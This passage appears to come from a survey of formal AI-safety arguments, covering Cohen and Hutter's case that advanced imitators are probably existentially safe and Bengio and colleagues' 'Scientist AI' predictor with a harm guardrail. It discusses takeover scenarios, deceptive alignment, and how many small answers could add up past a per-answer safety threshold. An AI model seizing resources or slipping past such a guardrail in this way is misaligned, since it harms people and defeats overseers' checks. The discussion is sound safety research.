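Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction even without these precautions. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept humanity's extinction if they had such control. A system that gained control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation of a person, and advanced imitators should imitate well.

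They reply to six arguments against this view. One comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2008 that good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to think about. A part of the predictor might make these choices in order to predict accurately, and might then infer that taking over the world's resources would improve its predictions.

Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would have no reason to think its choices affect the outside world. Until the prediction is finished, those choices have only changed a calculation inside a computer. A model that limits their effects to this calculation explains everything the part has experienced, and is simpler than one that also covers the rest of the world. A critic might object that the predictor must understand the world to predict people, and that the world includes the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter reply that describing what the computer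 actually does would not show what would happen if it did something else, so the larger model still needs an extra component.

This is a good reply if the part's goals are limited to the current prediction. It does not cover a part with long-term goals, which is the concern in deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter treat that case as a separate argument.

Cohen and Hutter also reply to the universal prior argument, in which intelligent beings simulate an important world that they could exploit. Cohen and Hutter point out that a simpler hypothesis is that the data come from some important, exploitable world, without any beings simulating it. Adding the beings does not shorten the description of where in that world to look, because they also have to pick the right location. If a hypothesis with such beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives.

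These replies make some takeover stories less plausible, but they do not prove that a trained imitator is safe. An imitator can match people closely on nearly every input and still act very differently on a rare one. A catastrophe would show that the imitation was poor, but only after the harm was done. The argument also does not apply to a system that developers later train with reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter say that some other kinds of AI are dangerous.

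### Which parts of the Scientist AI argument are proved?

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act. Their "Scientist AI", which only makes predictions, is meant to have intelligence but no goals, and very limited means to act.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* develops this into a formal argument about a predictor trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world. A separate guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much each answer, compared with no answer, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm (the logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. The argument therefore has to show that training is unlikely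 to produce a predictor that underestimates the harm.

The central theorem bounds the probability of a dangerous predictor by *C* × *R*, where *R* reflects how common such predictors are before training and *C* reflects how much training can favour them. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. The rest of the argument combines proofs, informal reasoning and assumptions.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
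| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant, so it favours no outcome over an equally probable mirror image of it | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R* | Proved if a finite *C* exists |
| Unjustified confidence becomes rare with enough training | Proved if the predictor approaches the exact posterior |
| *C* and *R* are small | Argued informally |
| The class contains a correct model of the world | Assumed |
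| The predictor interprets statements as people intend | Assumed, with informal support |
| The guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable when the predictor is exact | Assumed |

The last assumption matters because the guardrail judges answers one at a time. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the probability of harm starts at one in a million. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds by just under 0.1 and the increases added up, the probability would reach about 2%. According to the paper, designers must check or assume that this does not happen, for example by giving the whole series of answers a fixed risk budget. *AI Safety* presents Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

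In this argument, "safe" also means safe according to the posterior. If the training data contain no sign of some hazard, an exact predictor will overlook it and still count as safe under the theorem. The posterior averages over hypotheses, as did the ordinary imitator that opened the valve 65% of the time, so malign hypotheses with enough weight could distort it. The paper predicts, but does not prove, that they will have little weight under a broad and neutral prior.

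To show why *R* might be tiny, the paper gives the example of a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction of 10^(−20,000) of predictors would make them all. The paper notes that the theorem does not assume independence. In practice, one fault could cause many of the errors. A predictor that underestimated the harm of flattery might approve all 10,000 replies, and if 1% of predictors had that fault, *R* could be around 1%.

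Researchers could test claims that *R* is small by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute such a claim, but finding none would not prove it, because the search might have missed them.
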